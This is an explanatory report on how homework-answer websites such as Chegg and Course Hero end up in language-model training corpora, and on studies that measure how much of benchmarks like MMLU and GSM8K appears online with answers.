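# Homework-answer websites in AI training data and the measurement of reasoning

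## What are homework-answer websites, and how do their pages reach a training corpus?

Homework-answer websites publish answers to the questions that schools and universities set, including textbook exercises, problem sheets and old exams. Chegg, Course Hero and Brainly are among the best known. Their pages turn up in the huge collections of web text that companies use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this report, an answer site is any website made up mainly of course and exam questions with answers, and an answer-selling site is an answer site that charges for the answers.

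The overlap makes reasoning harder to measure. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and many benchmarks draw on the same exams and textbooks as the answer sites. A model that gets such a question right receives the same score whether it worked out the answer or saw it in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

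School algebra books have for generations included questions like this one: if one pipe fills an empty tank in 6 hours and another fills it in 3, how long do the two take together? A worked answer shows the steps as well as the result. Here, the first pipe fills 1/6 of the tank per hour and the second fills 1/3, so together they fill 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 of the tank per hour and take 2 hours to fill it.

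Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, or close versions of them, in a model's training data. Suppose that question is in a benchmark and also on a page in the training data. If the page doesn't include the answer, the contamination is question-only. If it includes the correct answer, the contamination is question-and-answer, and a model could score the point by recalling "2 hours" without doing any arithmetic. The distinction matters a lot for answer-selling sites because they charge for the answer. Some pages fit neither category because they give a wrong answer. Averaging the two times to get 4.5 hours is an easy mistake, and a model that memorized a page with that answer would lose the point.

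### Where the questions and answers come from

Chegg is the best documented of the paid sites because it files annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its *Form 10-K* (2026) reports "over a hundred million pieces of proprietary learning content". Chegg's 2025 lawsuit against Google gives a more exact figure, a database of 135 million questions, according to EMARKETER's *Chegg vs. Google*. The two figures are compatible, but neither comes with a breakdown by subject or a count of items with full worked answers.

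People write the answers for pay, or did until recently. The textbook publisher Pearson sued Chegg for copyright infringement in 2021. In its complaint, quoted by Publishers Weekly, Pearson alleged that Chegg hires thousands of freelancers to answer textbook questions, then posts the answers under the book's title, in the book's order of units and chapters. Nathan Schultz, then Chegg's chief operating officer, told Fortune that 150,000 subject experts create its content. Pearson was suing Chegg and Schultz was promoting it, but their accounts agree on the basic arrangement. Subscribers can also send in questions for an expert to answer, so a problem that a lecturer wrote for a single course can end up on the site even if it was never in a textbook.

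Chegg announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2023 to use GPT-4, and it now says that AI, computational engines and human experts together produce its step-by-step help. A developer who trains on a Chegg answer from 2025 may therefore be training on another model's output rather than on human reasoning.

Students on Course Hero can upload lecture notes, past assignments and exams to earn access to other people's uploads, or they can pay for a subscription. Study.com sells subscriptions to video lessons and has a large library of short homework questions answered by instructors. Both companies are private, so most counts of their content come from their own marketing.

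Brainly, Socratic and Doubtnut let students read answers for free. On Brainly, students post questions and other students answer them for points. The site earns money from advertising and a premium tier. Socratic began as a site where teachers and students wrote the answers, and it had launched its own homework app before Google bought it. Doubtnut, an Indian company, matches a student's photo of a problem to a recorded solution. Answer quality varies more on such sites than on those that hire people to write answers, since a student answering a question on Brainly may know only a little more than the student who asked it.

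Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites written by volunteers, who license their text for reuse. Readers vote answers up or down. It only partly fits the definition of an answer site, because most of the network is unrelated to coursework, but its mathematics and physics sites hold many textbook-style problems with careful solutions. The network has long released its content as bulk downloads, so a developer can get all of it without crawling any pages.

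### One page on its way into a corpus

If the pipe question and its worked answer are on a free page that needs no login, the usual first step into a training corpus is a web crawl, in which a program downloads web pages in bulk. The largest public crawl is Common Crawl, run by a small California nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and giving the copies away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that the archive held more than 9.5 petabytes and supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens (words and word fragments) for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. Each new crawl adds between one and four billion pages.

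Baack and the Common Crawl organization agree that its archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. The pipe page may be missing from one crawl and present in the next. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, so a page missing from Common Crawl may still be in their collections.

The crawler saves the page's code, and corpus builders then extract the text, discarding menus, adverts and boxes of related questions. Formulas typed as plain text survive this extraction, but formulas displayed as images are lost, and those that a script draws in the reader's browser often come out garbled or missing. If the student posted the solution as a photograph of handwriting, the extracted text contains only the question, so a page that shows readers both question and answer can contribute question-only contamination.

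Developers then filter the text, because the raw archive is full of error messages, abuse and junk. According to Baack, the usual techniques include keeping a single language, most often English, and applying crude rules, such as deleting pages with blacklisted words or keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Google used rules of this kind to make C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl that many other developers have reused. The punctuation rule could remove the key step from the pipe page. The line "1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2" would be deleted because it has no full stop, while the question and the result, "So the two pipes fill the tank in 2 hours.", would stay.

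Developers may also train a classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text they consider good. The research group EleutherAI did this for Pile-CC, another widely reused version of Common Crawl. As its examples of good text, it used pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times, and it chose the cut-off score to get the amount of text it wanted. A homework page's chance of passing such a filter depends on how closely its prose resembles the pages Reddit users share, and has little to do with whether its algebra is correct.

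Deduplication comes last. It removes identical pages or passages, and sometimes very similar ones. If a dozen sites have copied the pipe question word for word, deduplication may remove most of the copies. It is more likely to miss a reworded version, such as "Working alone, one inlet needs six hours to fill a cistern and a second needs three; how long with both open?" A text that asks the same thing as a test question in different words is called a semantic duplicate. Deduplication also compares training pages only with one another, so it can reduce twelve copies of a benchmark question to one but does not remove the last copy. That takes a separate process, decontamination, in which the developer looks for training text that matches benchmark questions and deletes it.

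What survives goes into the corpus alongside smaller collections that developers pick by hand, such as Wikipedia.

### What a crawler sees behind a paywall

On an answer-selling site, the pipe page has a paywall, and what the crawler saves depends on how that paywall works. The server may send the whole page, including the answer, and use a script in the reader's browser to hide the answer. It may send only part of the solution, perhaps its first line. Or it may send the answer only to logged-in subscribers, in which case the crawler gets just the question.

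The best evidence for the first arrangement concerns newspapers and magazines. Alex Reisner investigated Common Crawl for The Atlantic in November 2025, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the findings in detail. Many news sites send the full article and then run code to check whether the reader subscribes. Common Crawl's program never runs that code, so it saves the whole article. Reisner found millions of articles in the archive from publishers that normally charge, including The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Economist.

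The same may not be true of Chegg. A visitor without a subscription who follows a search result to a Chegg question normally sees the question, with an offer to subscribe where the answer would be. The company has a commercial reason to do this. It reports that the size of its catalogue brings in visitors, so it needs search engines to see the questions, but it sells the answers. A natural guess is that crawlers captured only the questions, though the page's code may also contain the hidden answer. Checking this requires opening the archived copies, site by site and year by year, and looking for the solution steps.

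Answers also reach the open web when people copy them from the sites. In its annual report, Chegg complains of unauthorized copying, "widespread digital dissemination" of its content, and other people obtaining subscribers' logins. Once someone reposts a Chegg solution on an open page, any crawler can collect it, and the training data may not show that it came from Chegg.

Many site owners now use robots.txt, a file of instructions that a crawler's operator may honour or ignore, to ask crawlers to stay away. PPC Land reports that the share of the thousand largest websites blocking OpenAI's crawler rose from 5 percent in August 2023 to over 35 percent a year later, and that by late 2025 more of these sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler than any other. The legal force of such requests is doubtful. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed part of a suit by the media company Ziff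 Davis against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company had not shown that instructions to bots count as a technological barrier under US copyright law.

Blocking also doesn't remove pages already in the archive. Publishers who asked Common Crawl to remove their work were told that the removal was 50, 70 or 80 percent done, but Reisner found no sign that anyone had altered the content files since 2016. Rich Skrenta, the organization's executive director, told Reisner of the file format, "You can't delete anything from it." So if an answer site was open to crawlers in 2019 and closed to them in 2024, its 2019 pages are still available to anyone who trains on the older crawls. Reisner also found that Common Crawl's public search tool wrongly returned "no captures" for more than a thousand domains, so that result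 is weak evidence that an answer site is missing from the archive.

### Licensing, and Chegg's suit against Google

Developers can also buy answers, although some websites publish the same kind of text for free. In its results for the first quarter of 2025, Chegg (2025) announced that it had licensed question-and-answer pairs to "two of the top ten technology companies in the world", which it did not name. The deals brought in $4 million that quarter, and Chegg expected another $7 million in the next. They covered less than 5 percent of its library and allowed it to sell the same material to others. If the library is the 135 million questions cited in the lawsuit and the second payment arrived as forecast, the buyers paid more than $1.60 per item.

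Chegg's licensing of its question-answer pairs is firmer evidence that answers from a paid site reach AI developers than anything about paywalls. Schultz, by then chief executive, described the buyers as language model companies, and Chegg warned in a later annual report that licensees may use the content to train models that compete with its own products. Licensed pairs come with the answer already attached to the question, and they don't lose formulas in text extraction. They also never pass through a public crawl, so an outside researcher who can search Common Crawl for the pipe question cannot search a private delivery from Chegg.

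On February 24, 2025, Chegg sued Google in federal court in Washington, alleging antitrust violations and unjust enrichment. The suit concerned AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to Claims Journal's *Google’s AI Previews Erode The Internet, Edtech Company Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Chegg argued in its complaint that publishers let Google crawl their sites in exchange for visitors, but that Google was now using the crawled material to answer questions itself, and the visitors had stopped coming. Chegg also claimed that the Overviews drew on its question database without attribution, and that publishers who refused to supply content for them risked losing their place in Google Search.

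According to MLex's (2025) summary of the motion, Google replied in May that publishers choose what to make available to its search index and that Chegg did not claim to compete with it. Chegg amended its complaint in June. On September 30, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed it, together with a similar suit by Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone. The weak point was the supposed bargain of content for traffic. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports that Mehta found an "expectation" on the publishers' side but no agreement with Google. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that he expressed some sympathy for publishers whose work Google reuses without payment, but held that antitrust law could not substitute for legislation. Chegg can appeal, and the ruling leaves open whether Google's use of the content infringes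 copyright.

The case offers little evidence about contamination, because a search engine can fetch and summarize a page when somebody types a query, even if the page was never in a model's training data. Even if Chegg is right about every Overview, that doesn't show that Google's models trained on its answers. The plaintiffs also raised training, arguing that Google would have to pay for it in a competitive market. But the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it assumed the alleged facts were true and considered only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. It never examined what Google's training data contains.

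## How much of the training data comes from these sites?

The leading AI developers do not publish the share of their training data that comes from answer sites, so outsiders estimate it from researchers' open corpora. In a general web corpus, the best-known answer-selling sites together probably supply between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the tokens. All answer sites, including the many small or free ones, may supply a few tenths of a percent. The share is much higher in corpora of only mathematical web pages, probably several percent of the pages.

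These judgements are rough because they rest on page counts, a ranking of sites and an automatic classification of web pages, none of which is a direct count of answer-site tokens.

Even a tiny share of a modern corpus is a lot of text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual size of training data between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens. If 0.01 percent of that corpus came from answer sites, they would account for 1.5 billion tokens, enough for five million question-and-answer pairs of 300 tokens each.

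### What developers disclose

California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) warns that many people who want to hold AI companies to account may not appreciate the limits of these laws. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's official template tells developers who scrape the web to list the top 10 percent of the domain names they collected from, by size of content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should also name the crawlers and give the period of collection. On paper, the list of domains could show that Chegg was among the larger sources, though not how much text came from it.

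Developers have not supplied those lists. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl without saying which of its crawls they used, so outsiders cannot look up the answer sites in those crawls.

Models that anyone can download are not much better documented. Penedo and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Llama 3 and Mixtral, two leading families of such models, is not public, and that outsiders know very little about how it was made. The estimates here therefore describe public corpora, and a private corpus could contain a larger or smaller share of text from these sites. Licensed answers, like those Chegg sold in 2025, would add to the total.

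### Counting pages

Common Crawl publishes a table of the 500 domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl. Blogspot leads with 19.4 million pages, 0.89 percent of the total, and Wikipedia follows with 4.3 million. Chegg, Course Hero, Brainly and Study.com are not in the table. The last domain listed has 77,909 pages, or 0.0036 percent of the crawl, so each of the four sites had at most that many, and together they made up less than 0.015 percent. Answers.com, a general question-and-answer site, is in the table with 95,571 pages.

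If each of the 135 million questions in Chegg's database has its own page, that crawl captured at most about one in 1,700 of them.

The table probably understates what older crawls contain. Stack Exchange is also missing, even though it is free to read. Common Crawl warns that its crawler obeys robots.txt and avoids overloading servers, so prominent sites tend to be underrepresented. A corpus like FineWeb, which draws on 96 crawls, includes pages collected before many large sites blocked AI crawlers.

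*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) describes two datasets that would allow a better count. One gives domain statistics for 96 crawls before any filtering. The other lists the web addresses in three training corpora, C4, Falcon RefinedWeb and CulturaX. *LLM-training-URLs* (nhagar, 2024), hosted on Hugging Face, contains 365 million addresses for C4, 968 million for Falcon and 7.18 billion for CulturaX. Comparing chegg.com's share of the crawls with its share of C4 would show whether Google's filtering rules raised or lowered the site's share. A share of 0.01 percent in C4 would mean 36,500 addresses. Even a complete count would not show whether the saved pages include the solutions, because the lists contain addresses rather than text.

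One set of published results, *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, does count the pages of a paid site. It covers pages that a scoring method, MEDU, rated most useful for MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. In the top-scoring tenth for the science subjects, chegg.com ranks fifteenth among all domains, with 40,781 of 29.4 million addresses, or 0.14 percent. Stack Exchange's main mathematics site has more than five times as many pages, while Course Hero, Brainly and Study.com all rank below Chegg. In the humanities list, eNotes, which sells study guides and homework help, ranks seventh with 0.38 percent, ahead of The Economist and The Washington Post.

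Chegg's 0.14 percent share is almost forty times the ceiling from the December 2025 crawl. Selection can explain only part of that gap, because a filter that keeps one page in ten can raise a site's share tenfold at most, and only if it keeps every page from that site. Chegg must therefore have made up at least 0.014 percent of the pages before selection, which is still nearly four times the ceiling. The most likely reasons for the remaining gap are that the pool was mostly in English, had been through some cleaning, and included older crawls.

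### Why pages and tokens give different shares

Models train on tokens, so a count of pages can mislead. The science selection holds about 40 billion tokens in 29.4 million pages, an average of roughly 1,360 tokens per page. Chegg's share of the tokens depends on whether its pages are shorter or longer than that. Three assumed lengths give very different results for the same 40,781 pages:

| Assumed average length of a Chegg page | Tokens from Chegg | Share of tokens |
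|---|---:|---:|
| 300 tokens | 12 million | 0.03% |
| 1,360 tokens | 55 million | 0.14% |
| 5,000 tokens | 204 million | 0.51% |

The shortest length roughly fits a brief question with a short answer, or a long question with no answer. If a paywall kept the solutions out of the saved text, Chegg's share of the tokens could easily be a fifth of its share of the pages. Course Hero's share of the tokens could instead be larger than its share of the pages, since students upload whole sets of lecture notes there. The full picture requires both counts, and *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) tallies the domains in C4 and several other corpora by document and by token.

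In 2023, The Washington Post worked with the Allen Institute for AI to rank the websites in C4 by number of tokens. C4 draws on 15 million websites, according to the method statement reproduced on the research blog beSpacific. The Post left out about a third of them, mostly because they no longer appeared to be online, and ranked the remaining 10 million.

Readers can look up a site in the ranking, and bloggers have reported some results. *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset* (Tietze, 2023) lists the Post's own site as eleventh, with 55 million tokens, or 0.04 percent of the corpus. Willison, in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, found 189,767 tokens from his personal site. The bloggers did not look up Chegg, Course Hero, Brainly or Study.com, but any answer site that ranks below the Post can make up at most 0.04 percent of C4.

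The limit is tighter for lower-ranked sites. According to an article on the journalism site Storybench, the top 1,000 domains contain only 8 percent of C4's tokens. Those domains average 0.008 percent each, so a site outside the top 1,000 can't have more than that. This is about 11 million tokens, or some 37,000 question pages at 300 tokens each.

The Post went further, suggesting that if a chatbot aces the bar exam, the reason is probably that "its training data included thousands of LSAT practice sites" (quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the secret list of websites*). This is a guess about the cause, and an odd one, since the LSAT is the admission test for law school and the bar exam comes after it. The Post is right, though, that study material is scattered over a great many sites. Because 92 percent of C4's tokens come from outside the top 1,000 domains, looking up a few famous names is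 bound to miss most of the answer sites.

### Counting by type of page

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of site names by sorting pages by content. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and reduced them to 200 billion with cleaning rules and deduplication. The smaller corpus still has 14.7 million domains with at most 1,000 pages each and about 18,500 with more.

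WebOrganizer, a system built by Wettig and colleagues, gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The team used two of Meta's Llama models to label sample pages, a smaller model for the first million and a very large one for another 80,000. They then trained a small classifier to predict those labels and ran it over the whole corpus. They have released the labelled corpus, so others can search the categories for particular sites.

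The "Q&A Forum" format makes up 0.8 percent of the corpus, or about 1.6 billion tokens, but it is a poor match for homework-answer sites. It covers user forums with an explicit question-and-answer format, and its examples are Quora and Stack Exchange. Most of Quora has nothing to do with homework, and much of Stack Exchange is about software.

The category also leaves out many pages that belong in the count. If the question about two pipes filling a tank appears on Stack Exchange with its solution, the page is a "Q&A Forum". On a discussion board, it could be a "Comment Section", a format that also covers forums and makes up 8.3 percent of the corpus. In an online lesson, it would be a "Tutorial". On Chegg, with the answer behind a paywall, it may be "Truncated", the format for incomplete pages, including those that require payment or a login. Truncated pages make up 0.9 percent of the corpus,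 but many of them are cut-off news articles, video descriptions or image galleries.

Classification errors add to the uncertainty. On pages where the large Llama model was at least 75 percent confident of the format, the small classifier agreed with it 91.8 percent of the time. That is good enough to describe the corpus broadly, but the remaining errors can badly distort the estimated size of a small category. If the classifier wrongly put 1 percent of all other text in Q&A Forum, the misclassified text would exceed the category's entire reported size.

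The topic "Science & Technology", which includes mathematics, physics and engineering, makes up 4.1 percent of the corpus. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent overall, so multiplying this share by the 0.8 percent for question-and-answer forums gives a crude estimate that science forums of this kind supply 0.03 percent of the tokens. The true figure is probably higher, because people ask more questions about physics problems than about celebrities or furniture. This estimate also excludes homework in history, literature and business. A plausible range for all answer sites is 0.03 to 0.8 percent, though the gaps in the category mean that neither end is a firm limit.

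### How quality filters raise the share

Wettig and colleagues measured what two popular quality filters do to the mix of pages.

FineWeb-Edu selects web pages for educational value, using a small model trained to predict a larger Llama model's ratings of how educational each page is. DCLM-fasttext favors pages that resemble a reference collection, which is mostly conversations with GPT-4, plus material from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In both sources, someone asks a question and gets an explanation, so a homework question with a worked answer resembles the reference collection.

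| Share of tokens | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q&A Forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Truncated | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |

FineWeb-Edu raises the share of Q&A forums by half, and DCLM-fasttext more than triples it. Both filters also raise the share of science content. Multiplying the two shares again gives a crude estimate that science forums make up about 0.2 percent of the data after either filter, roughly six times their share before filtering.

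By contrast, DCLM-fasttext removes most truncated pages. A paywalled page with only a question is likely to look truncated, while a page with a full solution resembles the text the filter was trained to select. A filter of this kind may therefore raise the share of answer sites and also shift the remaining contamination from questions alone towards questions with answers. The Truncated format is too mixed to prove this for Chegg or Course Hero. Checking it would mean reading their pages in the corpus before and after filtering.

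Filtering raised the share of Q&A forum text but reduced the amount. In these experiments the filters cut the corpus from 200 billion tokens to 30 billion. The cleaned corpus had about 1.6 billion tokens of Q&A forums, and DCLM-fasttext left about 0.8 billion, so it removed half of the forum text but 85 percent of the corpus as a whole. A developer with a fixed training budget can replace the discarded text by filtering a larger pool, and the model then trains on about three times as much question-and-answer text as it would have without the filter.

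Choosing training data to suit a benchmark can also raise the share of Q&A forums. Wettig and colleagues searched for the blend of formats that would best prepare a model for MMLU. They trained 512 very small models on different blends, then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict the best blend. It had 2.4 percent Q&A forums, three times the natural share. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, the predicted share was only 0.5 percent.

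To avoid contamination, the team tuned the blend using MMLU's training questions, not its test questions, but any copies of the test questions in the web pages would remain. A developer who wants better exam scores can thus end up with more pages from answer sites without looking for leaked questions.

### Mathematics corpora

Many developers add a separate corpus of mathematical text to the general web data. FineMath, OpenWebMath and InfiMM-WebMath are public examples, all made from web pages selected for mathematical content. Answer sites should be far more common in these corpora than in general ones, because the selection removes news, shopping and personal blogs but keeps algebra homework. If 1 percent of a general corpus is mathematics, the share that comes from a site publishing only mathematics could rise as much as a hundredfold.

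The URL lists of these corpora contain pages from Course Hero, Chegg, Socratic and Doubtnut. One Chegg address leads to a physics question about the fundamental frequencies of two organ pipes, and another to the solutions for the third edition of the textbook *The Mathematical Palette*. The Course Hero addresses include files with names like "121homework-5" and "pset1". The lists also include a copy of the solutions manual for *Shigley's Mechanical Engineering Design* on a document-sharing site, so answers can also get into a corpus from other kinds of sites.

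A listed address shows that a page is in the corpus, but not that the saved text includes the solution. A few addresses can't establish what share of the corpus comes from these sites, but two extracts of 100 addresses each from the lists give some idea of the scale. They contain six pages from Course Hero and two from Chegg, or 4 percent of the 200. If the extracts were random samples, the margin of error would put the share between about 2 and 8 percent. They may not be random, since neighbouring entries in such a list can come from the same part of a crawl. But even 2 percent would be more than a hundred times the upper limit for all four big sites in the December 2025 crawl, and an unlucky extract seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

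The smaller sites together account for more of the addresses than the famous ones. The same 200 addresses include pages from BrainMass, Jiskha, Vedantu, TutorBin, Weegy and several other sites that publish answers to coursework. Including these brings the total to about 22, or 11 percent. The exact number depends on how one classifies sites like GradeSaver, which offers both literature guides and textbook answers. The count excludes Stack Exchange and forums such as Physics Forums, which also have many textbook problems with solutions.

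A mathematics corpus can supply most of the answer-site text in the training data even if the corpus is a small part of that data. If it supplies 5 percent of the training tokens and 4 percent of its tokens come from answer sites, those pages make up 0.2 percent of the training data. That is several times what Chegg and Course Hero are likely to contribute through general web text. The share nearly triples if the developer trains on the mathematics corpus three times and on the rest of the data once. The same pages can also appear again in fine-tuning data, through collections such as WebInstruct that gather questions and answers from the web.

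## How often are test questions online with their answers, and does that raise scores?

Four groups of researchers have searched the web or a training corpus for questions from the MMLU benchmark. They found between 14 and 45 percent of them, usually with the correct answer. In the most recent comparison, models scored about ten percentage points higher on the questions that were online than on the rest. Some of that gap may come from recall, and some may arise because people post easy questions more often. Experiments that deliberately add test questions to the training data give better evidence about the cause. In one set, adding four copies of a question raised small models' accuracy by 6 to 16 points, though the gain could fade with further training.

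Nearly all of this evidence concerns leaked questions in general. Researchers have noticed MMLU questions on flashcard and tutoring sites but have not published a count of the test questions on answer sites.

### Why the same questions appear in both places

Old exams are an easy source of questions with reliable answers for benchmark developers. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) describes MMLU as a collection of academic test questions taken from Word and PDF files online. It describes ARC (school science) and C-Eval (Chinese exams) the same way. Students also upload old exams to homework-answer sites, so a question can be on one of these sites for years before a benchmark developer copies it from somewhere else.

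Copying continues after a benchmark comes out. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined where copies of questions from several benchmarks came from. Some were on the websites that the benchmarks had drawn on. Others were in online quizzes and newer datasets that reused the benchmarks, or in blog posts and papers that quoted a question as an example. One MMLU question asks what happens when a company extends its credit period from 30 to 60 days because all its competitors have. Xu and colleagues found a web page with the same question, the same four options and the correct letter underneath. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether such a page was copied from MMLU or shares an older source with it.

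### Searching the web for benchmark questions

Li and colleagues searched for six multiple-choice benchmarks. Common Crawl collects about 20 terabytes a month, too much for them to search in full, so they used Bing to find candidate pages. Each query was a question followed by its correct answer, so the query for the pipe question would end with "2 hours". When Bing returned a matching page, they checked whether its address was in Common Crawl's index. The Bing searches cost about $900.

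A page counted as a match if its METEOR recall score was above 0.75. METEOR measures similarity between sentences and tolerates small insertions and different forms of a word. Roughly speaking, three quarters of the query's words had to appear on the page in a similar order, within a passage at most twice as long as the query.

| Benchmark | Questions found | Found with the correct answer |
|---|---:|---:|
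| C-Eval | 45.8% | 40.6% |
| MMLU | 29.1% | 24.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 28.7% | 24.1% |
| HellaSwag | 12.4% | 12.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Winogrande | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The three benchmarks made from academic tests are at the top. Teachers and students share and discuss exam questions on ordinary web pages, although Li and colleagues note that people had usually expected such benchmarks to be fairly safe because crawlers often miss Word and PDF files. Winogrande, at the bottom, consists of questions people wrote from scratch for it.

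The search ended in October 2023, so these counts describe the web that developers trained on at the time. The number of copies had been growing quickly. For 2017 to 2020, the period that matters for Meta's first two Llama models, Li and colleagues found copies of only 8.7 percent of MMLU questions. Meta's count for Llama 2 was 11 percent. The growth is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it because Bing can't return old pages that have since gone offline.

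Questions from MMLU and the other benchmarks were found far more often with an answer than without one. The search queries may have contributed to this because they included the answer, which made pages containing it more likely to rank highly and pass the similarity threshold.

An address in Common Crawl's index also doesn't prove that the saved page contains the answer. A site might show Bing's crawler more text than it shows Common Crawl's. This is a serious concern with sites that sell answers, because they have a reason to control who sees them. Even if the saved page has the answer, the developer's filters might later remove the page or part of it.

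Some developers have found similar overlaps in their own checks. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 34 academic and professional exams and, according to Li and colleagues, found matches for more than 20 percent of the questions in nine exams and no matches in four.

### Searching the training text itself

Xu and colleagues avoided the problem of saved addresses by searching the text of several corpora. They built a compressed index of 46 terabytes, using a data structure that biologists use to search genomes. It let them find any string of characters in seconds and retrieve the surrounding text.

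They cut each benchmark question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, with a new string starting at every word, and calculated the share of strings that appeared in the corpus. They called a question "dirty" if the share was at least 80 percent, "suspicious" if it was between 20 and 80 percent, and "clean" if it was lower. The matching is exact, down to capital letters, so a pipe question reworded to be about inlets and a cistern would count as clean even if a page gave its full solution.

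The main corpus was DCLM-baseline, 17 terabytes of filtered web text collected up to 2022. In a sample of 1,000 MMLU questions, 27.7 percent were dirty and another 14.2 percent were suspicious. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, the dirty share was 0.2 percent. A more detailed table in the same paper implies 0.4 percent, but either figure is far below MMLU's. The dirty share was 3.2 percent for MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, though exact matching probably misses some copies because websites write the same formula in different ways.

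A corpus can also become contaminated long after a benchmark comes out. Xu and colleagues found 5.5 percent of the GSM8K sample in a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025. Most of these matches came from one dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The dataset pairs GSM8K questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot the errors. A model that memorized those solutions would do worse on GSM8K. The rate in a later 2025 snapshot was only 0.8 percent, so a single crawl is a poor guide to contamination in training data drawn from many crawls. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* publishes the rates for these benchmarks and accepts submissions of new ones.

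Xu and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the dirty questions by whether the answer was nearby. The results cover all 24 benchmarks in the study together:

| What the matching text contained | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 snapshot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Question and answer in the benchmark's form | 82.6% | 58.0% |
| Question, with the answer in other words | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 10.9% | 30.2% |
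| False match | 1.0% | 3.0% |

If MMLU followed the overall pattern in DCLM-baseline, about 23 percent of its questions would appear in that dataset with their answers. That is close to the 24.3 percent that Li and colleagues found with Bing, though the agreement could be partly luck.

Answers are much more common in the filtered DCLM-baseline corpus than in the unfiltered 2025 snapshot. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that quality filters favor pages with complete answers, but it doesn't confirm it. The two also cover different years, and the wrong GSM8K solutions raise the share without a correct answer in the snapshot.

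These figures may also miss some worked answers. GPT-4o-mini received only about 400 characters on either side of one matching string. The final result of a long solution can fall well beyond that, and the model would then have classed the page as having no answer.

### Two newer counts for MMLU

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks multiple-choice questions for flaws, including copies online. It searches Google for the question and its answer, then has GPT-5 judge whether the results contain the same or nearly the same item. Pages that only explain the relevant fact don't count. The tool flagged 45 percent of 1,000 MMLU questions.

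The researchers also had people search by hand for 229 questions from various benchmarks. When the tool flagged a question, they agreed 86 percent of the time. The tool missed many questions that they found, mainly because Google's search API returns fewer results than its public search page. The 45 percent figure may well be too low as a result.

During this manual search, the researchers found many exam questions on study aids such as flashcard and tutoring sites. This is the most direct link between benchmark questions and answer sites in these studies. The researchers noticed it while checking the tool and gave no count of sites or questions, but it fits their finding that questions from student exams are online more often than questions that paid workers or models wrote for a benchmark.

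Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, report a much lower figure, 13.8 percent of 513 MMLU questions. They used the search service Tavily and read only short extracts from the top five results. They counted a question if the extracts contained the correct answer and at least 30 percent of the question's eight-word sequences. An extract that stopped before the answer would not meet this test. Balepur and colleagues had tested Tavily for the same purpose and found it less reliable than Google. With GPT-5 as the judge, verdicts from Tavily searches matched human verdicts 58 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for Google.

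| Study | Where the researchers looked | What counted as a match | Share of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Li and colleagues | Bing, then Common Crawl's index | Similarity score above 0.75 | 29.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Text of DCLM-baseline | At least 80% of 50-character strings | 27.7% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Google | Same or nearly the same item, judged by GPT-5 | 45% |
| Reddy and Karmakar | Extracts from Tavily | At least 30% of eight-word runs, plus the answer | 13.8% |

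Chance differences between the samples can explain only about three points in either direction, so the rest must come from differences in methods and dates. A reasonable estimate is that a model trained on a large general web corpus could have seen a quarter to a half of MMLU in nearly the original wording. No one can give a firm figure for a closed model, because its developer may have removed the copies or added more through licensed data.

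Reddy and Karmakar also give rates for single subjects, with philosophy highest at 66.7 percent. They sampled only nine questions per subject, so that rate is six out of nine, and a different sample could easily give a very different rate.

### Blocking the websites that copy the questions

The first release of MMLU included a list of web addresses for developers to leave out of their training data, but those addresses accounted for only 1.5 percent of the copies Li and colleagues found, or about 60 out of 4,077. Blocking every page on the listed domains would still have caught only 21 percent. Li and colleagues explain that the links soon expire while the questions spread to other sites.

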